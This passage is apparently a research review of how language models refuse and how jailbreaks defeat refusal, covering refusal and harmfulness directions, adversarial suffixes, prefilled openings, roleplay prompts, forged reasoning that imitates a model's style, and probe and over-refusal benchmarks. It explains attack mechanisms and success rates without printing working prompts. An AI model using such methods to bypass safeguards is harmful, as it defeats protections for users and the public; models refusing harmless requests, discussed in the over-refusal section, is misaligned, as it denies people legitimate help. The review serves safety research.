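A chat user can't edit a model's activations, but text can have a similar effect. An adversarial suffix is a string of characters, found by computer search and usually meaningless to people, that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues examined one such suffix in Qwen 1.8B by running 128 harmful requests through the model with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

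The refusal direction was strongly active for the plain requests and for the same requests with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level seen for harmless requests. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew mainly on the request. With the adversarial suffix, they drew much more on the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

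This is one concrete way a prompt can stop a refusal, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one very small model. Jailbreaks that use a story, a translation or a past-tense question might work differently.

### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction was enough to disable most refusals, but other directions could also be involved. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used an optimisation method, rather than averaging activations, to search for directions that caused refusals when added and prevented them when erased, with little effect on answers to harmless requests.

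They found entire cones of such directions. A cone contains every mixture, in positive amounts, of the directions that define it. Two arrows at right angles on graph paper, for example, define a cone that fills the quarter of the sheet between them. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The higher-dimensional cones were less reliable, particularly in small models, where many of the directions inside them had little effect.

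Two directions at right angles can still belong to the same mechanism. When the researchers erased one, another at right angles to it also grew weaker in later layers, because those layers compute with the results of earlier ones. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if erasing either one left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this stricter test. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them at once produced more harmful answers, and erasing four or more worked better than erasing the direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method. If they were all versions of one mechanism, erasing several shouldn't have had much more effect than erasing one.

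Wollschläger and colleagues guided their search with example refusals and harmful answers that they generated using the original refusal direction. They acknowledge that using these same examples as targets for every direction may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

Other results also point to several components. In the Qwen models Kwon tested, no single direction predicted or controlled the decision to refuse well, though a probe using all the activations predicted it fairly accurately. In another small model, SmolLM2, one direction was enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer together. Yet steering the model along any of them led to much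 the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusal. The researchers propose that all the kinds share a core and that each also has its own parts, which affect how the model refuses more than whether it refuses.

The original direction remains useful in practice. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, from November 2026, still relies on a single direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, after checking that adding and removing it changed refusals as expected. A single direction can still strongly change what these models do, even though "refusal has one direction" is a poor description of how they work.

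### Three ways to make a model unsafe

If refusal has several parts, two models that answer every harmful request may have lost it for different reasons. In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made each model unsafe in three ways: training it to imitate harmful answers, using reinforcement learning to reward it for harmful answers it wrote itself, and suppressing its refusal direction. None of these methods is a jailbreak in the sense used here, because they all change the model's parameters, but they show that refusal can fail in very different ways.

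By the usual measure, the results were nearly identical. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, all the altered models scored about 4.6 or higher when asked directly. The original Qwen model had scored 1.04 and 1.60 on the two sets of requests. The differences appeared in other tests, as these results for Qwen show:

| Method | School maths problems solved (71.3% before) | Harmfulness when told to consider safety first | Effect of restoring the refusal direction |
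|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating harmful answers | 9.1% | 4.29 | almost none |
| Rewarding harmful answers | 69.4% | 1.53 | partial recovery |
| Suppressing the refusal direction | 69.4% | moderate reduction | strong recovery |

The model trained by rewards kept most of its abilities, and its internal representations stayed closest to the original's, with most of the change in later layers. When the researchers asked it to assess harmful requests instead of answering them, it still rated them as violations that a safe assistant should refuse. A reminder to think about safety restored much of its caution. Llama showed the same pattern, and the reminder reduced its score from 4.98 to 2.56.

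Models trained by imitation performed badly on the assessment task, and the reminder barely affected them. Kabir and Tiganj interpret this to mean that the training changed the network broadly and erased much of its explicit judgement of harm. But these models had also lost most of their ability to do maths, write code and follow instructions, so some of their failure to assess requests may come from general damage rather than a specific loss of safety knowledge. A gentler version of the same training might have produced a different result.

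Suppressing the refusal direction did the most localised damage, and restoring the direction largely repaired it. Suppression moderately reduced Qwen's ability to assess requests but barely affected Llama's. The three methods therefore don't all cause the same internal failure, and a high rate of harmful answers isn't enough to identify which failure has occurred. The refusal direction also can't fully explain refusal, because in the reward-trained models much of the original difference between harmful and harmless requests along that direction remained but no longer led to a refusal.

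### How far the findings apply to deployed chatbots

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because the experiments require access to a model's activations or parameters. Many have fewer than ten billion parameters. The largest that Arditi and colleagues tested had 72 billion, and they warned that their findings might not hold for leading commercial models or later models. *ShallowDefend* describes shallow safety training as a known property of current models, but cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 study for this.

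Kwon's results suggest that larger size or heavier safety training may help, but only partly. A compliant opening reduced refusals from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model with extensive safety training. Both still answered most of the harmful requests, though they refused more often than Qwen2.5-1.5B, where refusals fell to 3%.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can supply that opening. For commercial models, the company decides whether outsiders can. Anthropic once let developers do it to control the format of Claude's answers, as described in its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept prefilled answers, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno. This removes the most direct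 way to exploit shallow training on those models, though a user can still ask the model to begin its answer in a certain way.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this text can influence whether they refuse. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested such models on 100 harmful requests that they had refused. Changing the models' activations had less effect when the chain of thought was kept the same than when the models could rewrite it under the altered activations. A compliant chain of thought also made the models more likely to comply even when their activations were unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson likewise found that the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could lead it to refuse or comply. A single direction in the activations therefore explains refusal even less completely in these models than in the older chat models.

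The most direct evidence about how a commercial model refuses comes from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online research journal. The researchers' interventions were consistent with a direction that controls refusal, but they also found many separate refusal features, much as Wollschläger and colleagues would predict. They suspected that the direction described in earlier work represents harm in general rather than refusal. Arditi and colleagues had also noted that their "refusal direction" might stand for "harm" or "danger". The arrow in the graph-paper example could likewise represent either harm or refusal. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, later researchers isolated a separate harmfulness direction and found that it could stay active after a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing.

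## Does a chatbot still recognise harm when it complies?

If harm and refusal have separate directions, a jailbreak could weaken refusal but leave the recognition of harm intact. Researchers have looked for this by asking chatbots to judge requests that they answer under a jailbreak, and by measuring the harm and refusal signals inside smaller open-weight models.

### Judging a request and answering it

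In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, Timm and colleagues recorded how four leading models labelled 360 dangerous requests and how the models responded to them.

| Model | Labelled harmful (of 360) | Plain requests blocked before the model ran | Plain requests answered at least once in ten tries | Universal jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 360 | 100% | 0 | no |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 360 | 40% | 1 | no |
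| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 | 20% | 1 | yes |
| Grok 4.5 | 359 | 25% | 15 | yes |

The labels are almost identical, but only Gemini and Grok yielded universal jailbreaks. So a better ability to recognise harm in plainly worded requests can't explain why the other two systems didn't. Claude's perfect score is the least informative, because it may come from the filter.

The labels cover only undisguised requests, but Grok answered 15 of those. It labelled only one of the 360 requests harmless, so at least 14 of the 15 it answered counted as harmful. Seven of the 15 were about explosives or hacking. The provider's filter blocked no undisguised requests on those topics, so the labels for those seven probably came from the model itself. However, a request counted as answered if Grok answered it once in ten tries, so Grok may have refused the same request the other nine times.

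The rating task also differs from ordinary use. The model was instructed to label a request harmful if a responsible assistant should refuse it, which prompted it to consider refusal. A user asking for malware gives no such prompt, and a model that can apply a rule when prompted may still fail to apply it unprompted.

### Harm at the request, refusal just after it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the "refusal direction" represents refusal or harm, using harmful requests that chat models answered and harmless ones that they refused. The models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, and the requests contained no jailbreaks.

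The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those a few tokens later, at the end of the markers that chat software adds to show that the user has finished and the model should reply. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these markers were missing, which suggested that part of the decision to refuse forms there.

At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the other harmless ones. After the markers, the activations grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so the harmful requests it answered lay among the harmless ones. The researchers checked neighbouring positions, and both kinds of exception grouped by harm in every model only at the last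 token of the request.

The researchers' post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gives another possible explanation for this pattern. The later activations might still represent harm, but wrongly. If the model misjudged a harmful request as harmless, it would answer, and the request would fall in the harmless group for that reason. Comparing groups can't rule this out, so the researchers next changed the activations.

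### A question with the answers reversed

Zhao and colleagues built a harmfulness direction in the same way as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, but from activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides. Yet adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests. A model might refuse because it now treats the request as harmful, or because the added direction pushes it straight towards the words of a refusal.

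To separate recognising harm from refusing, researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm normally leads to a negative reply, but here it should lead to an affirmative one. A direction that represents harm should therefore push the model towards "Certainly", while a direction that triggers refusal words should push it towards "No".

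With a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, the models usually answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence on its own, because a direction that did nothing would also leave the answer unchanged. The results with harmful requests are stronger evidence. The models usually answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If that direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have reinforced the "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction also produced "No", as expected if the model then judged the request harmless.

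In the discussion under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, so the refusal direction may not represent refusal either. The researchers largely accepted this. They said the name describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by bringing out words the model has learned to refuse with. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly changes the opening words of an answer.

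These tests used plain requests, but Zhao and colleagues also measured the harm and refusal signals in jailbreak prompts, scoring each prompt by which group its activations were closer to. The refusal signal was generally low, while the harm signal stayed high for some types of jailbreak. In Qwen2, a simple classifier based on the harm signal flagged 75% of the successful jailbreaks that relied on persuasion. The model therefore still recognised harm in most of these cases, though in the other quarter the signal was too weak for the classifier to detect.

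They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harm signal hardly changed. Kabir and Tiganj used a different measurement and found that models trained to imitate harmful answers became bad at assessing requests. Both results can be true, because a model can keep activations that separate harmful requests from harmless ones but lose the ability to use them in a written assessment.

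The harm signal may form earlier in training than the refusal it normally triggers. An exploratory report, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, took harmfulness directions from snapshots of a model at different stages of training and added them to the finished chat model. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect of the expected kind, and directions from any later stage had a much stronger one. Pretraining apparently supplied some of the concept, and later training gave it much more influence over behaviour.

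### Where the two directions part

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the harm and refusal directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, as groundwork for a training method that links the two. The directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32. They grew less similar from about layer 20 to layer 28, and were nearly unrelated by layer 27. If this pattern reflects how the model works, harm and refusal are closely linked in the middle layers but can vary independently near the end, so a prompt could affect one without the other.

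The depth at which this happens depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B had no peak in the middle layers, and the similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. Yet Chua and colleagues compared five model families and listed Qwen among those with more entangled directions, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Llama and Gemma showed the cleanest separation.

They then measured successful jailbreaks of three types in Llama, and each left a different trace:

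- Prompts that give the model a rule-breaking persona kept the harm signal high but lowered the refusal signal.
- Prompts that another AI model had rewritten to sound innocent pushed the harm signal below its level for harmless requests, while the refusal signal was active.
- Prompts that hide the request in a programming task left both signals near their level for harmless requests.

Only the persona prompts clearly fit the idea that a model recognises harm and complies anyway. The rewritten prompts are hard to explain simply, because the refusal signal was active and the model still answered. Either a single direction misses part of what controls refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues' results would suggest, or the signal was too weak to matter. Chua and colleagues summarise their findings as showing that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their result for rewritten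 prompts contradicts this.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that the most effective jailbreaks it tested greatly reduced the harm signal, though some types did not. Jailbreaks therefore don't all exploit the same weakness. Translation into low-resource languages seems to resemble persona prompts, since Aziz and colleagues found that it also left the harm signal intact.

Chua and colleagues also measured the harm signal in the first 32 tokens of the answers. It was strong for persona prompts and rewritten prompts, at about the same level as for harmful answers in general, and moderate for the programming tasks. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it failed to recognise the request as harmful. The refusal signal had also returned for persona and rewritten prompts, but apparently too late to stop the model from complying. Similarly,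 Kwon found that strengthening a harm signal late in an answer rarely restored refusal.

But the harm direction for answers came from comparing harmful text with harmless text. A model writing bomb instructions will have activations typical of bomb instructions whether or not anything in it represents them as dangerous. The result shows that a monitor could detect the harmful text from the model's activations, but it is weaker evidence that the model is aware of a mistake.

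### Roleplay and matched requests

The directions in the previous studies have a related problem. Chua and colleagues, for example, took their harmful requests from one collection and their harmless ones from another. The collections also differ in subject and style, so a direction that separates them may partly reflect those differences.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, reduced this problem by writing a harmless counterpart to each harmful request that kept the topic, grammatical form and requested format and changed only the goal. They did this for 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, both standard benchmarks. Nobody independently checked the counterparts, and at least one was still harmful, but removing the known errors barely changed the results they affected.

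They placed both versions of each request inside four roleplays, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. The request stayed in plain language, without code or euphemisms. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Without roleplay, the models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With roleplay, the average refusal rates fell to between 0% and 10%.

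For all the models except Gemma, the plain requests came with a short system prompt that the roleplay versions lacked, so the missing prompt may explain part of the drop in refusals. Gemma had no system prompt in either case, and its refusals on AdvBench still fell from 53% to 4%.

### Two measures of what roleplay changes

Chowdhury and colleagues compared activations at the request and at the markers where the answer begins. At each place they subtracted the average for the harmless partners from the average for the harmful requests. The result is a contrast, an arrow like the one on the graph paper in the first section. They then asked how much of the contrast for plain requests was still there under roleplay:

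score = (δ · r) / |r|²,

where r is the contrast for plain requests, δ is the contrast for the same requests in a roleplay, and |r| is the length of r. To compute δ · r, multiply the matching coordinates and add the results. A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that nothing is left along it. The researchers call the score at the request "harmfulness retention" and the score at the start of the answer "refusal transfer".

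Take a model with only two numbers per token. Suppose the contrast at the request is (4, 0) for plain requests and (3.6, 1) under roleplay. Harmfulness retention is

(3.6 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 4² = 14.4 / 16 = 0.9.

At the start of the answer, suppose the contrast is (0, 5) for plain requests and (1, 1) under roleplay. Refusal transfer is

(1 × 0 + 1 × 5) / 5² = 5 / 25 = 0.2.

In this toy model, roleplay leaves the difference between harmful and harmless requests nearly intact where the model reads the request, but removes four fifths of it, measured along its original direction, where the model is about to reply. There, the difference shrinks from a length of 5 to about 1.4, or 28% of the original, and turns by 45 degrees, which leaves 71% of the remainder along the original direction. Together, these changes leave 0.28 × 0.71, or about 20%, of the original difference.

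The real results looked much like this. The table shows scores for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. It separates requests the model stopped refusing under roleplay from those it still refused.

| Model | Harmfulness retention, refusal lost | Harmfulness retention, refusal kept | Refusal transfer, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
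| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Qwen3 has no scores for kept refusals because it stopped refusing every request in this comparison.

Harmfulness retention was about the same whether the model refused or not, so it can't explain the difference in behaviour. Refusal transfer was two to three times as high when the model kept refusing. Even then it was only about 0.3, so these models could still refuse with most of the usual contrast gone. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, where lost refusals had retention between 0.79 and 0.88 and transfer between 0.09 and 0.25.

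Some comparisons rest on very few cases. In one roleplay, Llama stopped refusing 453 AdvBench requests and still refused four. The researchers repeated the analysis without the smallest groups and with a shared reference for both, and the gap in refusal transfer remained.

A more serious limitation is that these models process text from left to right, so anything after the request can't change the activations at the request itself. Part of each roleplay came after the request, and that part couldn't have lowered harmfulness retention, however the model interpreted it. The whole roleplay could affect the activations at the start of the answer, which came after it. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their comparison doesn't isolate a failure to pass information from the request to the start of the answer.

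### Bringing the refusal back

If the weakened contrast at the start of the answer causes the compliance, restoring it should bring back the refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the missing part, r − δ, and added it to the model's activations at that point. In the toy example this is (0, 5) − (1, 1) = (−1, 4). Adding it to the activations for the harmful requests, but not for their harmless partners, returns the contrast to (0, 5).

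They applied this change at one layer at a time to prompts that the models had stopped refusing under roleplay. At the best settings, Llama again refused all of them, in all four roleplays and on both benchmarks. Gemma refused between 76% and 100%, depending on the roleplay and benchmark, and Qwen2.5 between 71% and 100%. Qwen3 was less consistent. On AdvBench, the change restored nearly all refusals in two roleplays but almost none in a third. Erasing the contrast from plain requests made the models stop refusing up to 97% of them.

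These experiments show that activations at the start of the answer influence refusal. The percentages probably overstate the effect, because the researchers calculated the change to the activations from the same requests they tested it on, then picked the best of many layers and strengths.

Later experiments used separate requests for designing a change and evaluating it, although most of Llama's evaluation requests had appeared in earlier parts of the project. In these experiments, plain requests to Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 produced harmful answers 14% of the time. Adding only one part of the roleplay (the persona, the scenario or the answer instructions) raised this to between 18% and 26%, while adding all three raised it to 80%. Testing each part alone would have seriously underestimated their combined effect.

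The researchers then reversed the average change that the scenario made to the activations, in prompts without a persona. This cut harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points in the four models, but it also raised refusals of the harmless partners, by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. If a model refuses nearly everything, the reversal has only made it more likely to refuse and hasn't reconnected its behaviour to its judgement of harm.

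The study traced much of the scenario's effect in Llama to three attention heads in one layer. Replacing these heads' output with their output for the same prompt without the scenario reduced harmful answers by 56 percentage points, while doing the same for random groups of heads had no comparable effect. Attempts to find which later parts of the model these heads influence were inconclusive. The "safety relay" in the study's title, a link from recognising harm to refusing, is therefore still a hypothesis.

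### Does a readable signal amount to knowing?

On a modest definition, a system knows that a request is harmful if it holds information that tracks harm and uses that information for something. A probe establishes only the first part, because the researcher reads the signal, not the model. Zhao and colleagues' reversed question also provides evidence for the second, because changing the harm signal changed the model's own judgement of the request. Kabir and Tiganj's reward-trained models meet the definition too, since they rated requests as violations but still answered them when asked directly.

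A stricter definition would require the model to recognise that answering this request, in this setting, would do harm. The roleplay results don't establish that. Breaking into a network is a dangerous subject in any setting, but helping with it may be acceptable in an authorised security exercise. The signal at the request might represent the dangerous subject, and the weaker contrast at the start of the answer might represent a conclusion that the setting makes helping acceptable. On that reading, the model complies because the roleplay has misled it, not despite recognising that its answer would do harm. Zhao and colleagues raised a similar objection about their own groups, but answered it only for plain requests.

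Chowdhury and colleagues' scores are averages over groups of requests, which adds to the uncertainty. The average contrast can be strong even when the model barely distinguishes many individual requests from their harmless partners.

A more direct test would ask the model whether the complete jailbreak prompt is harmful, then compare its verdict with its answer to the same prompt. Models' written reasoning offers similar evidence. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues in which models gave harmful answers under roleplay even when their reasoning acknowledged the safety risks. It is hard to argue that the roleplay had hidden the danger in those cases. Reasoning also did little to prevent compliance. Under roleplay, Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 92% of the AdvBench requests when it reasoned first and 97% when it answered immediately.

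A developer can use the signal to block harmful answers whichever definition is right, but the definition affects which answers are blocked. A monitor that responds to dangerous subjects will block both the roleplay jailbreak and the legitimate security exercise that the jailbreak imitates.

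## When is the model's concept of harm itself at fault?

A monitor that reads a model's harm signal can only be as good as that signal. Some jailbreaks leave the signal intact, but others weaken it, so that a dangerous request starts to resemble a harmless one inside the model. Models also refuse innocent requests that contain an alarming word. Sometimes they treat a user's text as their own reasoning. In other cases, the request doesn't contain enough information for anyone to tell whether answering it would do harm.

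### When a disguised request looks harmless

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, mapped where jailbreak prompts fall in a model's activation space. They recorded the activations of three Llama models and Gemma-7B at the last token of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to reduce each activation from thousands of numbers to two. In the Llama models, the harmful and harmless requests formed separate clusters.

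The researchers drew a line from the centre of the harmful cluster to the centre of the harmless one and measured how far along it each jailbreak prompt lay. In Llama-2-7B, plain harmful requests lay about 6% of the way along. Three automated attacks moved them further:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Failed prompts | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Computer search for a suffix | 20% | 50% |
| Repeated mutation of a whole prompt | 17% | 49% |
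| Rewriting by another AI model | 59% | 68% |

For each attack, the prompts that worked had moved further towards the harmless centre than those that failed. But failed rewritten prompts had moved further than successful suffix prompts, so a request's position on this line can't fully explain whether the model answers it. The last two rows are also based on only 11 and 6 successes. In Gemma-7B, however, where the clusters overlapped heavily, successful rewritten prompts had moved slightly less than failed ones.

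Lin and colleagues then tested whether moving a prompt along the line helps an attack. When they made this movement the goal of the suffix search, its success rate rose from 41% to 69% on Llama-2-7B and from 26% to 62% on Llama-2-13B. The same change did little for the mutation attack on most models and reduced its success on Gemma from 60% to 46%.

As in the graph-paper example, the line between the clusters could represent refusal as easily as harm. The researchers themselves call it the "acceptance direction".

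Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested a wider range of attacks in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, with 25 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and four chat models. They built their harmfulness direction by pairing each harmful request with a harmless version, which ChatGPT wrote using most of the same words. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the request.

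But the size of the drop didn't predict how well a jailbreak worked. Prompts that buried the request among unrelated tasks or poems tended to lower the signal most, but in Vicuna 13B they succeeded 79% of the time with tasks and 33% with poems, compared with 97% for the best attack. On Qwen1.5 14B, an evil persona succeeded 97% of the time with a smaller drop. Ball and colleagues measured the signal at the marker that closes the request, where other work had found a signal for refusal. When they built the direction from all the tokens in the request instead, the drops were smaller in three of the four models. Part of the drop may therefore have reflected weaker refusal rather than weaker recognition of harm. They describe their evidence as correlational.

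They also found signs that very different jailbreaks have something in common. For each type, they computed the average change it made to the activations, then subtracted that change from the activations for successful prompts of other types. On average, 0% to 14% of these prompts still worked, depending on the model and the type subtracted, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random direction of the same length. But what the jailbreaks share isn't necessarily a weaker harm signal.

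*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) examines successful jailbreaks one at a time, because one explanation may not fit every jailbreak, or even every topic. For each jailbreak, it looks for a small set of changes to the model's activations that would bring the refusal back. Each change restores one interpretable feature to its value for the plain request. In Llama-3.1-8B, this took six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed after 20. The most important changes were at the words of the request in the early layers, and almost all at punctuation and the markers after it in later layers. This suggests that at least some jailbreaks affect how the model represents the request, and not only whether it refuses.

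The timing of that reading may matter too. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, studied prompts in which an innocent word stands for a dangerous one. In Llama-3-8B, the word kept its innocent meaning in the early layers and acquired the dangerous one only after the layer where a refusal direction had the most effect. The dangerous meaning would then appear early enough for the model to answer the request, but too late for it to refuse. The researchers also suggest that the word may carry a mixture of both meanings, with too little of the dangerous one to trigger a refusal.

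### Words that sound dangerous

A model that judged harm by vocabulary would refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words (over-refusal) and answer harmful requests that avoid them. XSTest, the first dedicated test of over-refusal, uses 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later test with 80,000 prompts, OR-Bench, covered 32 models from eight families and found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests.

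Over-refusal is easy to miss in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts from real conversations, and some of those prompts may really have been harmful. Over-refusal is easier to see with requests that merely sound dangerous. Two of the jailbreak defences studied in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) refused fewer than 1% of science, maths and coding questions, but on XSTest, which tests such requests, they raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points, from 12% without a defence.

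Developers can train against such mistakes. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes 18 kinds of harmless training prompts that look dangerous, including figures of speech, satire, historical discussion and words with two meanings. The researchers removed any prompts that a separate safety classifier judged harmful. A model trained on the rest should learn that an alarming word isn't enough reason to refuse, though it could instead learn to make exceptions only for those 18 kinds.

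Kwon tested harmful and harmless requests with and without alarming words to separate the effect of harm from that of vocabulary. A small model refused all the harmful requests even without alarming words. It refused 59% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous and 8% of those that didn't. The words therefore caused many mistaken refusals, but the model didn't need them to detect harm. This seems to conflict with Sorokoletova and colleagues' finding that swapping explicit vocabulary between poems and prose changed whether Qwen3-14B refused. The studies used different models, and alarming words may matter more when the style is unfamiliar and offers fewer other clues.

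### When the probe has learned the wrong thing

Researchers who use probes face the same problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the collections they were trained on. On other collections of harmful requests, they often did worse than guessing, and one probe on Llama-3.1-70B recognised 0.4% of the requests in AdvBench. A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original collections.

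The researchers then removed the harm from the requests but kept their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified these new questions as harmless only 8% to 37% of the time. When the researchers reworded the same questions to remove their typical phrasing, the probes were right 83% to 100% of the time. The probes had evidently learned how people word harmful requests in these collections, along with some typical vocabulary.

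More varied training data doesn't necessarily fix this. Kwon's probe wrongly flagged 12% of XSTest's safe prompts, and 64% after training on harmful requests from several sources. A strong "harm signal" may therefore partly reflect wording, unless it comes from matched pairs of requests like those Chowdhury and colleagues wrote.

A probe's failure doesn't mean the model is at fault. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the same models directly whether requests were safe, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. The models had the information, but the probes had relied on an easier signal.

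### Different training, different shortcuts

A 2026 experiment tested whether the method of safety training affects which shortcuts a model learns. The researchers trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B each in three ways on the same 20,000 examples: imitating good answers, imitating answers that included written reasoning, and preferring good answers to bad ones. In all three models, training on written reasoning produced a different refusal direction from those produced by the other two methods, which were more similar to each other.

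The models also failed on different attacks. Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to roleplay and similar framings after plain imitation training, but much less so after the other two kinds of training. Qwen resisted these framings after all three kinds, but every version of it was vulnerable to encoded requests.

The researchers attribute the weakness of the imitation-trained models to a few attention heads that respond strongly to particular words. They took the link between such heads and vocabulary from earlier work and didn't test it by changing the words. Their descriptions of which components produce refusals in Qwen are also inconsistent. The differences in vulnerability, measured on 60 requests per type of attack, are better supported than this explanation. Those differences suggest that two models trained on identical examples can learn different refusal rules, which would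 be expected if the examples fit more than one rule.

### Mistaking who is speaking

A model can also judge a request correctly but then be misled about who approved it. Chat software wraps each piece of text in markers that show whether it came from the developer, the user, the model or an outside tool such as a web browser. Reasoning models have further markers for their own chain of thought. A model should trust its own reasoning but treat a user's claims more cautiously.

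In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models follow these markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five kinds of marker and trained probes to identify the kind from the activations. Because the text was the same each time, the probes could only learn the effect of the markers.

The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening between a user and the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no markers and 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as the user's text. Although the probe was not trained to detect style, text written in the style of reasoning produced the same pattern in the activations as text marked as reasoning. In four open-weight models, the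 probes likewise identified text in the style of a user mostly as user text, even when it was marked as coming from a tool.

Attackers can use this to jailbreak a model. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests. The reasoning imitated the target model's style and concluded that the request was allowed. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of 313 harmful requests when asked directly or attacked with standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, success rates exceeded 80% on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% on three GPT-5 models.

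Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument can't have mattered much. Rewording the forged reasoning to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The probe's estimate that the forged text was reasoning also fell, from 79% to 29%. The model's real reasoning averaged 68%, lower than the original forgeries.

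The attack succeeded 9% of the time with the forgeries that the probe rated least like reasoning, and 90% of the time with those it rated most like reasoning. Half the forgeries were reworded versions, so this trend partly reflects the difference between the two styles. A separate experiment on prompt injection provides some independent support. The researchers hid the same command in web pages 1,000 times, varying only the text around it. An agent obeyed 2% of the time when its internal representation of the command least resembled a user's instruction, and 70% of the time when it most resembled one.

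Ye and colleagues conclude that models currently resist such attacks mostly by memorising known patterns. They tested the probes only on open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is an inference that the same confusion explains the GPT-5 results. But if they are right, being fooled by forged reasoning is a different failure from losing the concept of harm, because a model could represent the request as dangerous and still mistake the forged conclusion that it may answer for its own.

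### When the text doesn't settle the question

Even a perfect reader would sometimes be unable to tell whether a request is harmful. A security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a software flaw, one to repair it and the other to exploit it. Suppose 990 defenders and ten attackers send an identical question. A model that sees only the question has to treat them all alike. Answering helps the ten attackers, and refusing turns away the 990 defenders.

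If helping one defender is worth b and helping one attacker costs h, answering is better on balance when

990 × b > 10 × h,

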